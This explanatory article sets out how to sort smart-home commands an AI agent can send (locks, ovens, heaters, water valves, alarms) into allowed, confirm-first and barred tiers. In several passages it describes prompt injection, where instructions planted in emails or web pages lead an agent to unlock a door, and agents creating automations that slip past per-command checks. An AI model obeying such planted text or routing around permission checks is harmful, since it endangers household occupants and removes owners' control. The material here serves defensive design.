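# Risk tiers for connected-device actions an AI agent may take unattended

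## What an AI agent can tell a device to do, and the three permission classes

Risk tiers sort the commands an AI agent can send to connected household devices, such as door locks, ovens, heaters, water valves and burglar alarms, by how much harm each command could do. A command's tier determines whether the agent may send it without approval, must get a person's approval first, or may not send it at all.

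The need for such rules is fairly recent. Older voice assistants mostly matched a spoken phrase to a command that a programmer had foreseen, so users had to ask for the air conditioner by name. Shivam's *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* describes how Amazon's Alexa+ assistant turns on the air conditioner when a user remarks that a room is too hot. The software chooses the device, and if others were available it might open a window instead.

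An *agent* is a language-model system that chooses and issues device commands. In *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, Zhou (2026) distinguishes the model inside an agent, which supplies the reasoning, from the agent itself, which splits up the task, calls tools and combines the results. A *command* is one operation on one device with its settings, such as "unlock the front door" or "set the oven to 200 °C". A command runs *unattended* when no person reviews it between the agent's choice and the device's action, even if people are home.

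Home Assistant is widely used open-source home-automation software that owners can connect to an AI agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* page describes MCP as an open standard that lets AI software use tools and information from other services.

### From a sentence to a moving bolt

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Lock up, I'm going to bed." The agent's software already has a list of tools, which under the Model Context Protocol it gets by sending the home platform a tools/list request. The reply gives each tool's name, description and accepted settings. The model compares the person's instruction with the available tools and writes a tool call, which is only a short piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its settings.

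The home platform receives the call and translates it into the radio or network protocol the lock uses. In Home Assistant, most operations pair a type of device with an action. The essay *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026) lists several, including lock.unlock, climate.set_temperature and alarm_control_panel.disarm. The bedtime request would become lock.lock, aimed at the front door, and a motor would then drive the bolt.

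A lock can receive a command and still fail to lock the door, so an agent that reports "done" once it has sent the call may be wrong. Home Assistant has separate states for "locking" and "locked", and a separate trigger for a lock that jams.

Actions with similar names can also have different physical effects. Home Assistant's *Open lock* page distinguishes "unlock", which only changes the lock to its unlocked state, from "open", which unlatches the door on locks that support it, so a visitor can push it open right away. An agent told to "let her in" could reasonably pick either action.

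The same command can do different things on different devices, which makes rules harder to write. Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists a generic "turn on" and "turn off" for many kinds of device. In a 2024 copy of the Home Assistant test code, "turn on" locks a lock but opens a cover (the software's word for blinds, shutters and garage doors). A rule that treats "turn on" as harmless would therefore let an agent open the garage, so rules need to check the device as well as the command name.

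### Where a permission check can sit

The earliest way to restrict an agent is to limit which devices it is offered, since it can't operate a lock that the owner never offers it. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page describes a set of tools named Device control, which reaches only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. A second set can perform any action on any device, but only for administrator accounts. The standard settings offer both sets, so if an owner exposes only three lamps and leaves those settings unchanged, an agent using an administrator account can still control every other device.

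The AI app itself can also require permission. Claude, for example, asks before it uses a Home Assistant tool, unless the user chooses to always allow it. This matches the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, which recommends that there "SHOULD always" be a human able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" in capitals marks a strong recommendation and "MUST" a requirement, so unattended operation goes against the recommendation without breaking the protocol.

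An app decides which calls need a prompt partly from labels that the tool's supplier attaches. A March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains the four yes-or-no labels now in use, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a tool has no labels, the app should assume the worst on all four. The maintainers warn that a supplier can label a tool falsely, and they advise app developers to keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls, meaning fixed rules that give the same answer every time.

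The labels also suit home devices less well. They work for files and databases, where "destructive" means something like deletion, but switching on a fan heater deletes nothing. Locking and unlocking a door both change something in the home and are both easy to repeat, so the labels give an app little basis for telling them apart. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and rely instead on sandboxing, which confines software to a sealed-off environment. That is reasonable for code, but there is no obvious way to sandbox an oven.

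The check can also sit in a third place, between the agent and the platform, where separate software (a *permission engine*) returns allow, ask or refuse for each command. *Childproofing the Control Plane* argues for this design but calls it conceptual, and its author had not yet connected the components. Zhou's review of existing systems arrives at a similar sequence. The model proposes an action, a policy layer handles permission and user confirmation, and a fixed verifier restricts the action to valid ones. The device receives a command only after these steps, and an audit log records the result.

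The platform can also enforce the check. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that when Google opened its home platform to outside agents in September 2026, it blocked them from unlocking doors. Unlike a prompt inside one app, a block in the platform applies to every outside agent the owner connects. It still covers only the traffic that passes through it, and Shivam points out that Google's own assistant, Gemini, reaches the same devices by a separate path.

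### Three kinds of unattended action

"Unattended" sounds like a single condition, but the amount of human review that has already happened differs a good deal from case to case.

In a live request, somebody has just asked for something, so they're awake and probably looking at a phone or standing near a speaker. They have reviewed the goal, though perhaps not the commands. *Childproofing the Control Plane* uses the request "Make the house comfortable". An agent might adjust the heating and close the blinds, but nothing in the goal would stop it from also unlocking a door for airflow. Even a narrow request like "Let the delivery person in" doesn't specify which door to open or for how long. Still, the person is there to notice a mistake and answer a question.

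A scheduled task runs at a set time or after a set event. Nijhof (2026), in *2026.10*, the notes to Home Assistant's October release, explains that an automation starts when a trigger occurs, such as the sun setting or a door opening. A person who writes the automation "at 23:00, lock the front door" chooses the exact command in advance. But if a person tells an agent "at 23:00, check the house and secure it", the agent chooses the commands at 23:00, when that person may be asleep or on a plane.

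An agent with access to the platform's settings could also write an automation that turns on a heater every morning. A check on the agent's tool calls would then cover the one request to create the automation, but might not cover the heater commands that follow. *Childproofing the Control Plane* proposes forbidding agents from making lasting configuration changes, and this gap seems a good reason to do so.

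An agent acts on its own initiative when nobody has asked for anything at that moment. For example, a moisture sensor detects water on the kitchen floor, and the agent decides to shut a valve. The owner may have told it earlier to look after the house, but nobody has reviewed this specific goal or the command. Nobody is expecting a question either, so an approval prompt sent at 3 a.m. may go unread until 7.

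### Allowed, confirm-first and barred

A command is *allowed* if the agent may issue it without asking. These are the only commands that can run unattended.

A *confirm-first* command runs only after a person approves that particular request. A user who selects "always allow" in an AI app permanently removes the tool from this class. If the tool is a generic "turn on", an approval meant for a lamp could extend to every other device the tool can reach. If nobody answers, the command doesn't run, so for an agent running unattended at night, confirm-first amounts to a refusal. That is fine if the command would turn on an oven, but possibly harmful if it would shut off the water to a burst pipe.

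A *barred* command is one the agent may not issue even if a person asks it to. The person must use another route, such as a key, a wall panel or the manufacturer's own app. The best reason for restricting owners in their own homes this way is that the agent can't be sure who is asking. Language models follow instructions that they find in text, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers warn that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. A sentence that reads "the owner wants the door open" is therefore weak evidence that the owner asked. Barring the command means the agent doesn't have to judge who is asking, though it is less convenient for the owner.

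*Read-only access* is a separate permission that lets an agent check, for example, whether a door is locked, but not lock or unlock it. Home Assistant has a setting, off by default, that limits agents to tools marked as read-only. The setting applies only to the main address where agents connect, not to the additional addresses that each provide one set of tools.

Reading a device's state can be risky even though it doesn't operate anything, because some readings are much more sensitive than others. *Childproofing the Control Plane* contrasts "Kitchen lights are on" with "No one is home and the alarm is disarmed", which would be useful to a burglar. The danger also depends on what else the agent can do. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out. An agent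 that can read a household's presence sensors and incoming email, and can send replies, has all three even if it can't control any devices.

### Four criteria and ten commands

Four criteria do most of the work of placing a command in a class:

- *Physical hazard* is the chance and severity of injury, fire, flood or damage caused by the device's action.
- *Security impact* is how far a command weakens protection against intruders or surveillance.
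- *Reversibility* is whether people can undo the consequences of a command, as well as the device's state, and how fast.
- *Occupancy* is who is in the home when the command runs, including whether they are awake and able to respond.

In a hypothetical but ordinary house, two adults live with a seven-year-old and a grandmother who sleeps on the ground floor. The two adults have connected an agent that can issue ten commands through Home Assistant.

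| Command | What happens in the house |
|---|---|
| Light on | The hall lamp comes on. |
| Lock | A motor drives the front-door bolt. |
| Unlock | The motor withdraws the bolt. |
| Arm alarm | The alarm starts reacting to doors, windows and movement. |
| Disarm alarm | The alarm stops reacting to them. |
| Oven on | The electric oven heats to a set temperature. |
| Oven off | The elements switch off and the oven slowly cools. |
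| Portable heater on | A smart plug passes current to a fan heater in the grandmother's room. |
| Close water main | A motorised valve cuts off water to the whole house. |
| Open water main | Water returns to every pipe and tap. |

Eight of the ten form opposite pairs because the two directions often carry very different risks, a difference called *risk asymmetry*. You may want to sort all ten by intuition into allowed, confirm-first and barred before reading on. Most people will probably allow the light and hesitate over unlocking the door.

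The heater is harder to classify than it looks, because the platform may have no record that it is a heater. The agent sends "turn on" to a plug, the same command it would send if the plug powered a lamp. Unless somebody has recorded what the plug powers, a rule that lets the agent switch plugs also lets it run the heater in a room where an elderly woman is asleep. If the family swaps the heater for a radio in spring, the command stays the same but the hazard largely disappears.

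When a pipe bursts, anyone would want the water main closed within seconds. But closing it also cuts off water to anyone in the shower and to any fire sprinklers that share the supply. Making the command confirm-first protects against a false alarm from a damp sensor, but if there's a real leak while everyone is asleep, the water keeps running until somebody wakes up and answers.

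## Rating the harm a command can do

The idea of rating each device command by its risk is older than AI agents. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for smart-home apps, the small programs that owners install on platforms such as Samsung SmartThings. SmartThings gave apps permission by function, so an app that only needed to lock the front door at 9 p.m. could also unlock it at any hour. According to an earlier security analysis cited there, more than 55% of SmartThings apps had more access than they needed.

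Their objection to this arrangement is that opposite commands carry unequal risks. Turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off might leave dinner uncooked. Unlocking a door can let a burglar in, while locking it might shut somebody out. A permission that covers both commands therefore exposes the owner to the riskier one, even if the app only needs the other.

Asking the owner about every operation separately may not help, because people pay little attention to permission requests. In a study of Android phones that Rahmati and colleagues cite, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and 3% could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Tyche limits the number of requests by grouping each device's operations into low, medium and high risk. An app with high-risk access to a lock can also use the lock's less risky operations,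 on the assumption that an owner who trusts an app to unlock the door won't mind it locking the door.

### Who rated the operations

Three specialists in connected-device security rated 146 operations across 61 types of device. The team averaged their ratings and treated the averages as the correct answers. It then recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked each of them to rate half of the operations from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("would not allow").

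Half of the recruits read only a short description of each operation, such as "Turn on connected devices". The other half also read a misuse scenario, which for that operation was somebody leaving a space heater on long enough to cause a fire. The team then removed people who seemed to be clicking at random, based on clues such as a family size of minus two. This left 116 people in the description-only group and 94 in the scenario group, with roughly 50 ratings per operation in each.

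The team used K-means clustering, a procedure that puts similar numbers together, to divide each group's average ratings into three risk levels.

| Raters | Low | Medium | High | Lowest average in "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 62 | 58 | 26 | 2.84 |
| Users, description only | 19 | 45 | 82 | 2.43 |
| Users, with misuse scenario | 20 | 57 | 69 | 2.6 |

The correlation between users' and experts' ratings was 0.6 for people who read only the descriptions and 0.75 for people who also read the misuse scenarios. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Rahmati and colleagues conclude that users' assessments closely match those of experts. That seems right about which operations are riskier than others, but a correlation doesn't show whether one group rates operations as riskier overall. Users put about three times as many operations in the high group as the experts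 did, so a platform that asked for confirmation based on users' ratings would ask far more often than one that used experts' ratings.

"High" is also a relative label. In all three groups it starts below 3, the score for "concerned", because the clustering always produces a top cluster, however worried the raters are. The experts were security researchers, so the study's reference ratings for ovens and heaters don't come from people who study fires.

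Some of the results are odd but sensible. Reading whether a door is locked came out as high risk, while locking it came out as medium risk, because an app could publicise when the door is open. Turning a switch on and turning it off both came out as high risk because what is plugged in is unknown, and turning it off could cut power to a refrigerator or life-support equipment.

### Where the 60% comes from

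Rahmati and colleagues converted three existing apps to the new permissions. An app that locks doors at a set time lost the ability to unlock them. An app that sounds a siren when it detects smoke lost the ability to silence the siren. The third app switches devices off when the home uses too much energy. It kept the ability to switch them both on and off, because both commands were high risk for switches.

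Apps can reportedly still do their jobs with access to 60% fewer high-risk operations. The team's lists of operations suggest that this was a drop from five to two, which is a very small count to express as a percentage. The figure also depends on each app having one fixed job. An agent asked to "make the house comfortable" has no fixed list of commands it needs, so there is no similar excess to remove. The argument from risk asymmetry still applies to agents because it concerns the devices rather than the software that controls them.

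Tyche predates language-model agents, and its influence looks modest. *New Problems and Solutions in IoT Security and Privacy* (2019) made risk asymmetry one of its research themes and repeated the 60% figure. *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser* (2021), which describes a smart-home security system, cites Tyche. No permission scheme for language-model agents seems to build directly on it. Zhou ranks home actions from simple queries and lighting up to cameras and door locks, with stronger approval for higher-ranked actions, but treats "door lock operations" as one class. An agent would presumably need the same approval to lock the door as to unlock it.

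### Severity and probability

Tyche's raters gave one number for how concerned they felt, which mixes how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Product-safety regulators estimate the two separately. National authorities in the European Union report dangerous products to one another under *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the general law on product safety. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024, sets out how the authorities determine the level of risk.

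The assessor starts with a harm scenario, which is the shortest chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm, in at most five steps. The harm then gets one of four severity levels:

- *Level 1* needs first aid, and people usually recover completely.
- *Level 2* may need a visit to hospital, and any effect on the person's functioning lasts no more than six months.
- *Level 3* normally needs a hospital stay and affects functioning for more than six months, or permanently.
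- *Level 4* is or could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability.

The severity levels already partly reflect reversibility, since they depend on how fully people recover. The assessor then estimates the probability of each step in a scenario, multiplies these to get the probability of the whole scenario, and uses a grid to combine that probability with the severity level.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
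|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 5 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
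| 1 in 1,000,000 or less | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A harm is rated "serious" once its probability reaches 1 in 100 at severity level 2, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 or 1 in 10,000 at level 4. One step up in severity therefore counts the same in the grid as a tenfold rise in probability. A level 1 harm is never rated serious, even if it is almost certain to happen.

If a product has several harm scenarios, the highest rating counts. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019), an earlier version of the method, advise against adding the risks together, because someone could easily think of hundreds of scenarios and the total would then depend mostly on how many they listed.

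### Rating "oven on" and "unlock"

The grid is for products, so it needs some adjustment to rate commands. In the examples below, the probability covers every time the agent issues the command over ten years. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

**Oven on.** The first scenario is a fire in the example household:

1. At some point the agent turns on the oven when nobody is in the kitchen and somebody has left a plastic tray inside (1 in 10).
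2. The tray catches fire and the fire spreads beyond the oven (1 in 20).
3. Somebody in the house suffers life-threatening burns or breathes in enough smoke to be in danger (1 in 20).

Multiplying these gives 1 in 4,000. The harm is level 4, so the rating is serious.

The seven-year-old could also touch the hot oven. According to the 2019 guidelines, children may feel the heat of a surface only after about eight seconds, by which time they are already burned. Suppose the chance is 1 in 2 that the agent at some point heats the oven while the child is nearby and no adult knows it is on, 1 in 10 that the child then touches it, and 1 in 10 that the burn needs a hospital visit but heals within six months. That gives a 1 in 200 chance of a level 2 injury, which is rated high. The burn is 20 times as likely as the fire, but the command takes the fire's rating because it is higher.

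The guidelines also recommend repeating the calculation with lower and higher estimates. If the chance of the fire spreading is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20, the probability of the fire scenario falls to 1 in 20,000 and its rating drops to high. So the command's rating is either high or serious, and better information about oven fires would help settle which.

The choice of period matters even more. If the agent turns on the oven 200 times a year, it does so 2,000 times in ten years, so a ten-year risk of 1 in 4,000 is about 1 in 8 million per use. On the grid, that per-use figure would give the same fire risk a rating of low. A rating for a command is meaningless unless it states the period it covers.

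**Unlock.** This command mainly has a security impact, so the first scenario is a theft:

1. The agent unlocks the front door at a bad moment and it stays unlocked (1 in 2).
2. A thief tries the handle during that time (1 in 100).
3. The thief gets in and takes the family's belongings (1 in 2).

The result is 1 in 400. The regulation describes each severity level a second way for harms other than injury, which authorities use when other EU product laws protect interests such as property or public security. Level 2 is a negative effect that specialists can reverse within a certain period, and level 3 is one that takes them significant effort to reverse. An insured theft looks like level 2, so the rating is high. If the thief takes things that the family can't replace, level 3 seems more accurate and the rating rises to serious.

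The thief might also meet the grandmother and injure her badly. If that happens in one of every 50 such thefts, the overall chance is 1 in 20,000. That is also rated high at level 4, so the answer still depends on how the assessor classifies the theft.

The opposite commands rate much lower in ordinary conditions. A cold dinner or being locked out for ten minutes is level 1 harm, which is too low to be rated serious. Half-cooked chicken might justify level 2. Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that being locked out could be much worse for an elderly person or a young child, and their study surveyed only adults. The rating for the same command can change depending on who is at home and how long the device runs.

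### Multiplying scores that are only ranks

Many risk assessments use a simpler calculation, in which the assessor scores likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system built on a language model, ranks attacks by multiplying likelihood and impact scores. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why multiplying such scores doesn't work. The scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

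Suppose an oven fire scores 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while a theft through an unlocked door scores 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the fire and 6 for the theft, so the theft ranks higher. Some assessors number the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is equally legitimate. The fire then scores 16 and the theft 8, so the fire ranks higher even though neither risk has changed.

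Grids can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats a fuel-leak example from earlier work by the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second leak rates higher because each spill is worse. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Their ratings can be worse than chance when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. Household commands probably fit that pattern, since an agent might switch on the wrong lamp every week but start a fire in only one home out of thousands.

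The EU method avoids part of the problem because it multiplies actual probabilities rather than multiplying a probability score by a severity score. The grid still depends on a judgment that one severity level is worth a factor of ten, but anyone can see and dispute it. Cox recommends using such grids with caution and explaining the judgments behind them. The broad probability bands are still a weakness, since 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 9,000 get the same rating at every severity level.

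Krisper would replace grids with ranges of real values, such as expected losses. That would be better if the data existed, but nobody has years of accident records for agents that operate ovens. A cruder option is to take the highest score, as *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) does for office and network software. In its example, a plan that combines a firewall change scored at 9.5 with a database restore scored at 7.0 gets 9.5 overall. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it is valid for ordinal scales, but it doesn't account for several moderate risks adding up.

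### Comparing a fire with a burglary

Rating harms this way assumes that they all belong on one scale. A burn and a broken leg can both be rated by medical severity, but it is much less clear where to place a stolen laptop or the feeling that somebody has been in your bedroom.

European law deals with the two kinds of harm separately. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected products. According to the law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, the act puts smart door locks, security cameras and alarm systems in its "important" class, while a coffee machine stays in the default class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. The classification reflects the machine's role in security and doesn't measure how badly it could burn somebody.

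Money is one possible common scale. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fire* estimates that fire cost England £12.0 billion in the year ending March 2020. Its method is similar to that of the department's earlier report on the cost of crime, so an average fire and an average burglary could be compared in pounds. But the Home Office says that the social effects of fire can't all be priced, and the same is surely true of burglary. The averages also include fires and thefts quite unlike the ones an agent might cause. For some victims, psychological harm may be the worst part of a burglary, and Britain's *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* has a separate section on it.

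Another way is to use the EU's second set of severity descriptions, which grades other harms by how hard they are to reverse. This puts fire and burglary on the same four-level scale, though phrases such as "significant negative effect" leave a lot to the assessor's judgment.

For most commands, it seems better to keep the physical-hazard and security-impact ratings separate. An agent's designer can rate "oven on" high for physical hazard and "unlock" high for security impact, then restrict both without deciding which is worse. The designer has to compare the two kinds of harm when a command reduces one and increases the other. If the smoke alarm sounds and the agent considers unlocking the front door, it has to weigh an easier escape against an unsecured house. Whoever writes the rule for that case has to make the trade-off, because a grid of ratings doesn't settle it.

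### When somebody wants the harm

The probabilities for the oven and the lock describe accidents. Under the EU regulation, assessors start with an intended user using the product in a foreseeable way. The 2019 guidelines also allow for scenarios that nobody would expect, even ones with very severe injuries, on the grounds that these "will always have very low probability". That is reasonable for an iron or a hammer, but an attacker can deliberately cause an unlikely sequence of events.

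In the theft example, the chance that a thief would try the door while it was unlocked was 1 in 100. If the thief causes the agent to unlock the door, perhaps with an instruction hidden in an email, the thief is already waiting outside and is certain to try it. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance over ten years that somebody plants an instruction that the agent follows, and a 9 in 10 chance that they then get in and steal something. The overall probability is about 1 in 56, compared with 1 in 400 for the accidental version. At level 2, this raises the rating from high to serious.

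EU law recognises this kind of risk. Mondaq's *Regulation on general product safety* explains that the criteria for judging whether a product is safe now include the cybersecurity features it needs to protect it against "malicious third parties" who could affect its safety. So an assessor can add a hostile scenario to the accidental ones and take the highest rating as usual. The 1 in 50 is hard to estimate, though, because there is little history to base it on, and a trick that works on one agent may work on thousands of others the next day.

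Another reply is to leave that probability out, assume the hostile command has arrived, and rate only how bad the result could be. Tyche's misuse scenarios come close to this, since people had to imagine the command running against their interests. The EU regulation also lets authorities presume a serious risk without a full assessment in some cases, including when a product's hazard will probably cause level 3 or 4 harm and users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves, as when a woman is asleep beside a fan heater.

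Rating commands by severity alone can go too far, because almost any command has some terrible outcome. If the agent turns off the hall lamp while someone is on the stairs, that person could fall and break a hip, so the lamp would be rated as dangerous as a heater. It makes more sense to rate every command for accidents, taking their probability into account, and to add a severity-only rating for commands that an attacker would have a reason to send. "Unlock" and "disarm alarm" clearly belong in that group, and "heater on" probably does too.

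## Reversibility, running time and who is at home

In the theft example, a thief had a 1 in 100 chance of trying the front door while it was unlocked. That chance depends on how long the door stays unlocked, and the harm depends partly on who is home. So the rating for "unlock" can change from one hour to the next.

### Undoing the command and undoing the harm

Most household commands have an opposite that restores the device's previous state, such as relocking a door, re-arming an alarm or switching off a heater, but the opposite command doesn't undo what happened in between. If someone entered while the door was unlocked, relocking it ten minutes later won't recover anything they stole, and they may still be in the house.

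Restoring the state can also take time. An oven stops heating when it receives the "off" command but stays hot enough to burn someone for a good while.

A few commands cannot be undone, such as deleting a smart lock's activity log. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) asked people which actions they would let others perform on their smart-home devices, and deleting the log was the one people permitted least often. Deletion also makes other harms harder to discover, because the log would show whether anybody came in.

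People seem to react strongly to irreversible actions by agents too. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages and change files. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. Emailing a professor scored 4.65, while the other four tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the email, named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of that task.

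Checking which file to hand in for a graded assignment received the lowest score, although the researchers had classed that task as high-stakes and irreversible. The agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting. This is a good reason to rate a command by what it does rather than by how important its subject sounds.

Pochampally and colleagues warn that their study can't isolate irreversibility, because the email also reached another person. Unlocking a door has both features, since a burglary is hard to undo and the command gives outsiders a way in. The result may well carry over to locks, but none of the tasks involved a home device.

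### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time from a command to its detection, plus the time needed to correct it. Suppose the agent mistakenly unlocks the front door of the example house while everybody is out:

1. At 14:00 the bolt withdraws, and the lock sends a notification to one of the adults at work.
2. At 14:22 she reads it.
3. At 14:25 she has opened the app and sent the "lock" command, and the lock reports "locked".

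Detection took 22 minutes and correction took 3, so the exposure window was 25 minutes. Noticing the notification immediately would have saved most of that time, while a faster motor would have saved only a few seconds. If the door had swung open, the bolt would have extended without securing it, and somebody would have had to go home. A 40-minute journey after she read the notification would have made the window at least 62 minutes.

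A lock that relocks itself after five minutes would reduce the risk of theft, provided the door was closed. Suppose the 1 in 100 chance in the theft example assumed the door was unlocked for 25 minutes, and that a passing thief is equally likely to try it at any minute. With relocking, that chance falls to 1 in 500, and the probability of the whole theft falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,000. This lowers the rating on the EU grid from high to medium.

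The hostile version of the theft is still rated serious, because a waiting thief needs only a few seconds.

Time limits therefore help with some harms much more than others:

| Harm | Effect of a shorter running time |
|---|---|
| A passing thief finds the door unlocked | Falls roughly in proportion to the minutes |
| A fan heater sets fire to bedding | Falls, and may disappear if the heater stops before the bedding gets hot enough |
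| Somebody touches a hot surface | Changes little once the surface is hot |
| A thief is waiting for the door to unlock | Changes very little |
| A burst pipe floods the kitchen | Gets worse if the limit reopens a closed water main |

If a platform automatically reversed every command after ten minutes, it would relock doors and switch off heaters, but it would also restart leaks by reopening valves that had been closed to stop them.

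### Permission that expires

A platform can limit how long a permission lasts as well as how long a device runs. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home system in which a root language-model agent divides a person's request among manager agents, each responsible for a group of devices. The managers can propose commands but have no standing authority to carry them out. For each command that would change a device's state, the root agent checks the proposal against a policy file and, if the policy permits it, issues a short-lived *actuation lease*.

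The lease names the manager, the device or class of device, and the permitted operation with its range of settings. It also includes an expiry time, a written reason for later review, and the versions of the policy and the home's recorded state that the root agent used to make its decision. The software that drives the device rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, out of scope or based on an outdated state.

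A late command therefore does nothing. The manager must read the home's current state and request a new lease before trying again. Zhan and colleagues tested this by restarting a manager, which then tried to send a command left over from before the restart. The system rejected stale commands in all five trials and expired or invalid leases in another five, with no false rejections.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test home had about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. The researchers assumed that agents might crash but would not act maliciously. The root agent is a language model, so a hidden instruction could presumably cause it to issue a valid lease for a bad command, as long as the policy permitted that type of command.

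Leases would also suit confirm-first commands. If an agent asks at 3 a.m. whether to turn on the heater and somebody taps "yes" at 7, the grandmother may have left the room by then, or the seven-year-old may be playing in it. A permission that expires would prevent the old request from running, and the agent would have to ask again.

A lease limits when a command can start, but not how long the device then runs. A command that arrives one second before the deadline could turn on a heater that runs all night. The heater needs a separate timer, preferably in the plug or the heater itself, because an "off" command from the agent will never arrive if the agent crashes first.

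HearthNet requires a fresh lease for every command that changes a device's state, which would include "heater off". If the system rejects that command because it arrives late, the heater stays on. Leaving a device on is usually riskier than turning it off, so it makes more sense to put strict deadlines on "on" commands and accept "off" commands at any time, except where cutting the power could itself hurt somebody.

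### Who is in the house

Someone at home may notice a mistake and stop it sooner, but the device can also hurt them. Which effect is stronger depends on the device and the person.

| Who is at home | Heater turned on by mistake | Front door unlocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The heater can't burn anyone in the house, but a fire could grow unnoticed | A thief can take their time |
| An awake adult | They may hear the fan and switch it off | They may hear the bolt and relock the door, or they may meet the thief |
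| The grandmother, asleep | She may not wake until the room is full of smoke | She may wake to find a stranger in her room |
| The seven-year-old, alone | The child may touch the heater | The child may wander outside |

Having someone at home can make a command safer or riskier, depending on the command. "Close water main" is usually safest when the house is empty, because nobody is using the water, but "oven on" is probably safer with an awake cook in the kitchen than in an empty house.

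Being at home also doesn't guarantee that someone can respond. The grandmother might be awake and smell burning but be unable to reach the plug. A confirmation request doesn't necessarily help her, because it normally goes to the phone of whoever set up the agent. That person could be at work and approve turning on a heater in a room they can't see.

It would be better to ask the person next to the device, if they can answer. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people's homes, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, especially to avoid surprise and physical risk. They were happier for it to act unprompted when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication.

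### What people want others to control

He et al. recruited 425 American adults through Mechanical Turk. Each participant considered one of 22 "capabilities", specific actions such as turning lights on or off. They decided whether each of six people could use it always, sometimes or never: a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. They then said whether each of eight circumstances should affect the decision.

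The answers differed between commands on the same device. Averaged across the six relationships, 32.5% of participants would never let the other person play music through a voice assistant, but 59.7% would never let them use it to order something online. This supports rating each command, as Tyche did, rather than each device.

Relationships made an even larger difference. Averaged across the capabilities, 93.5% of participants would always give access to their spouse, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for a neighbour. Many would let a young child use devices temporarily under supervision.

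The user's age mattered to 78.1% of participants on average, more than any other circumstance. Recent use of the device mattered to 51.7%, and who else was nearby mattered to 43.6%. Participants who cared about who was nearby disagreed about how it should affect access. Some would allow more when they were present themselves because they could supervise, while others would allow less because the other person could ask them, so a platform can't assume that everyone wants the same occupancy rule.

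The study spread 425 people over 22 capabilities, so only about 19 answered for each one, and the averages are more reliable than the figures for any single capability. It also left out high-wattage appliances, and participants were mostly imagining situations they hadn't faced.

A bigger limitation is that the survey asked about people, not agents, which have no age and aren't in any particular room. If a babysitter asks the agent to do something, the survey suggests that the babysitter's limits should apply, but the platform then has to know that the babysitter asked.

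### What people want agents to control

More recent surveys do cover agents but provide little information about occupancy. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Household tasks averaged 2.09, close to "a moderate amount". Travel scored 2.40, and mental health and emotional support scored 1.51.

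One of the five household scenarios was adjusting lighting, temperature and energy settings. The scenarios averaged fewer than 60 responses each, so the researchers did not compare individual tasks. They also did not ask who would be at home.

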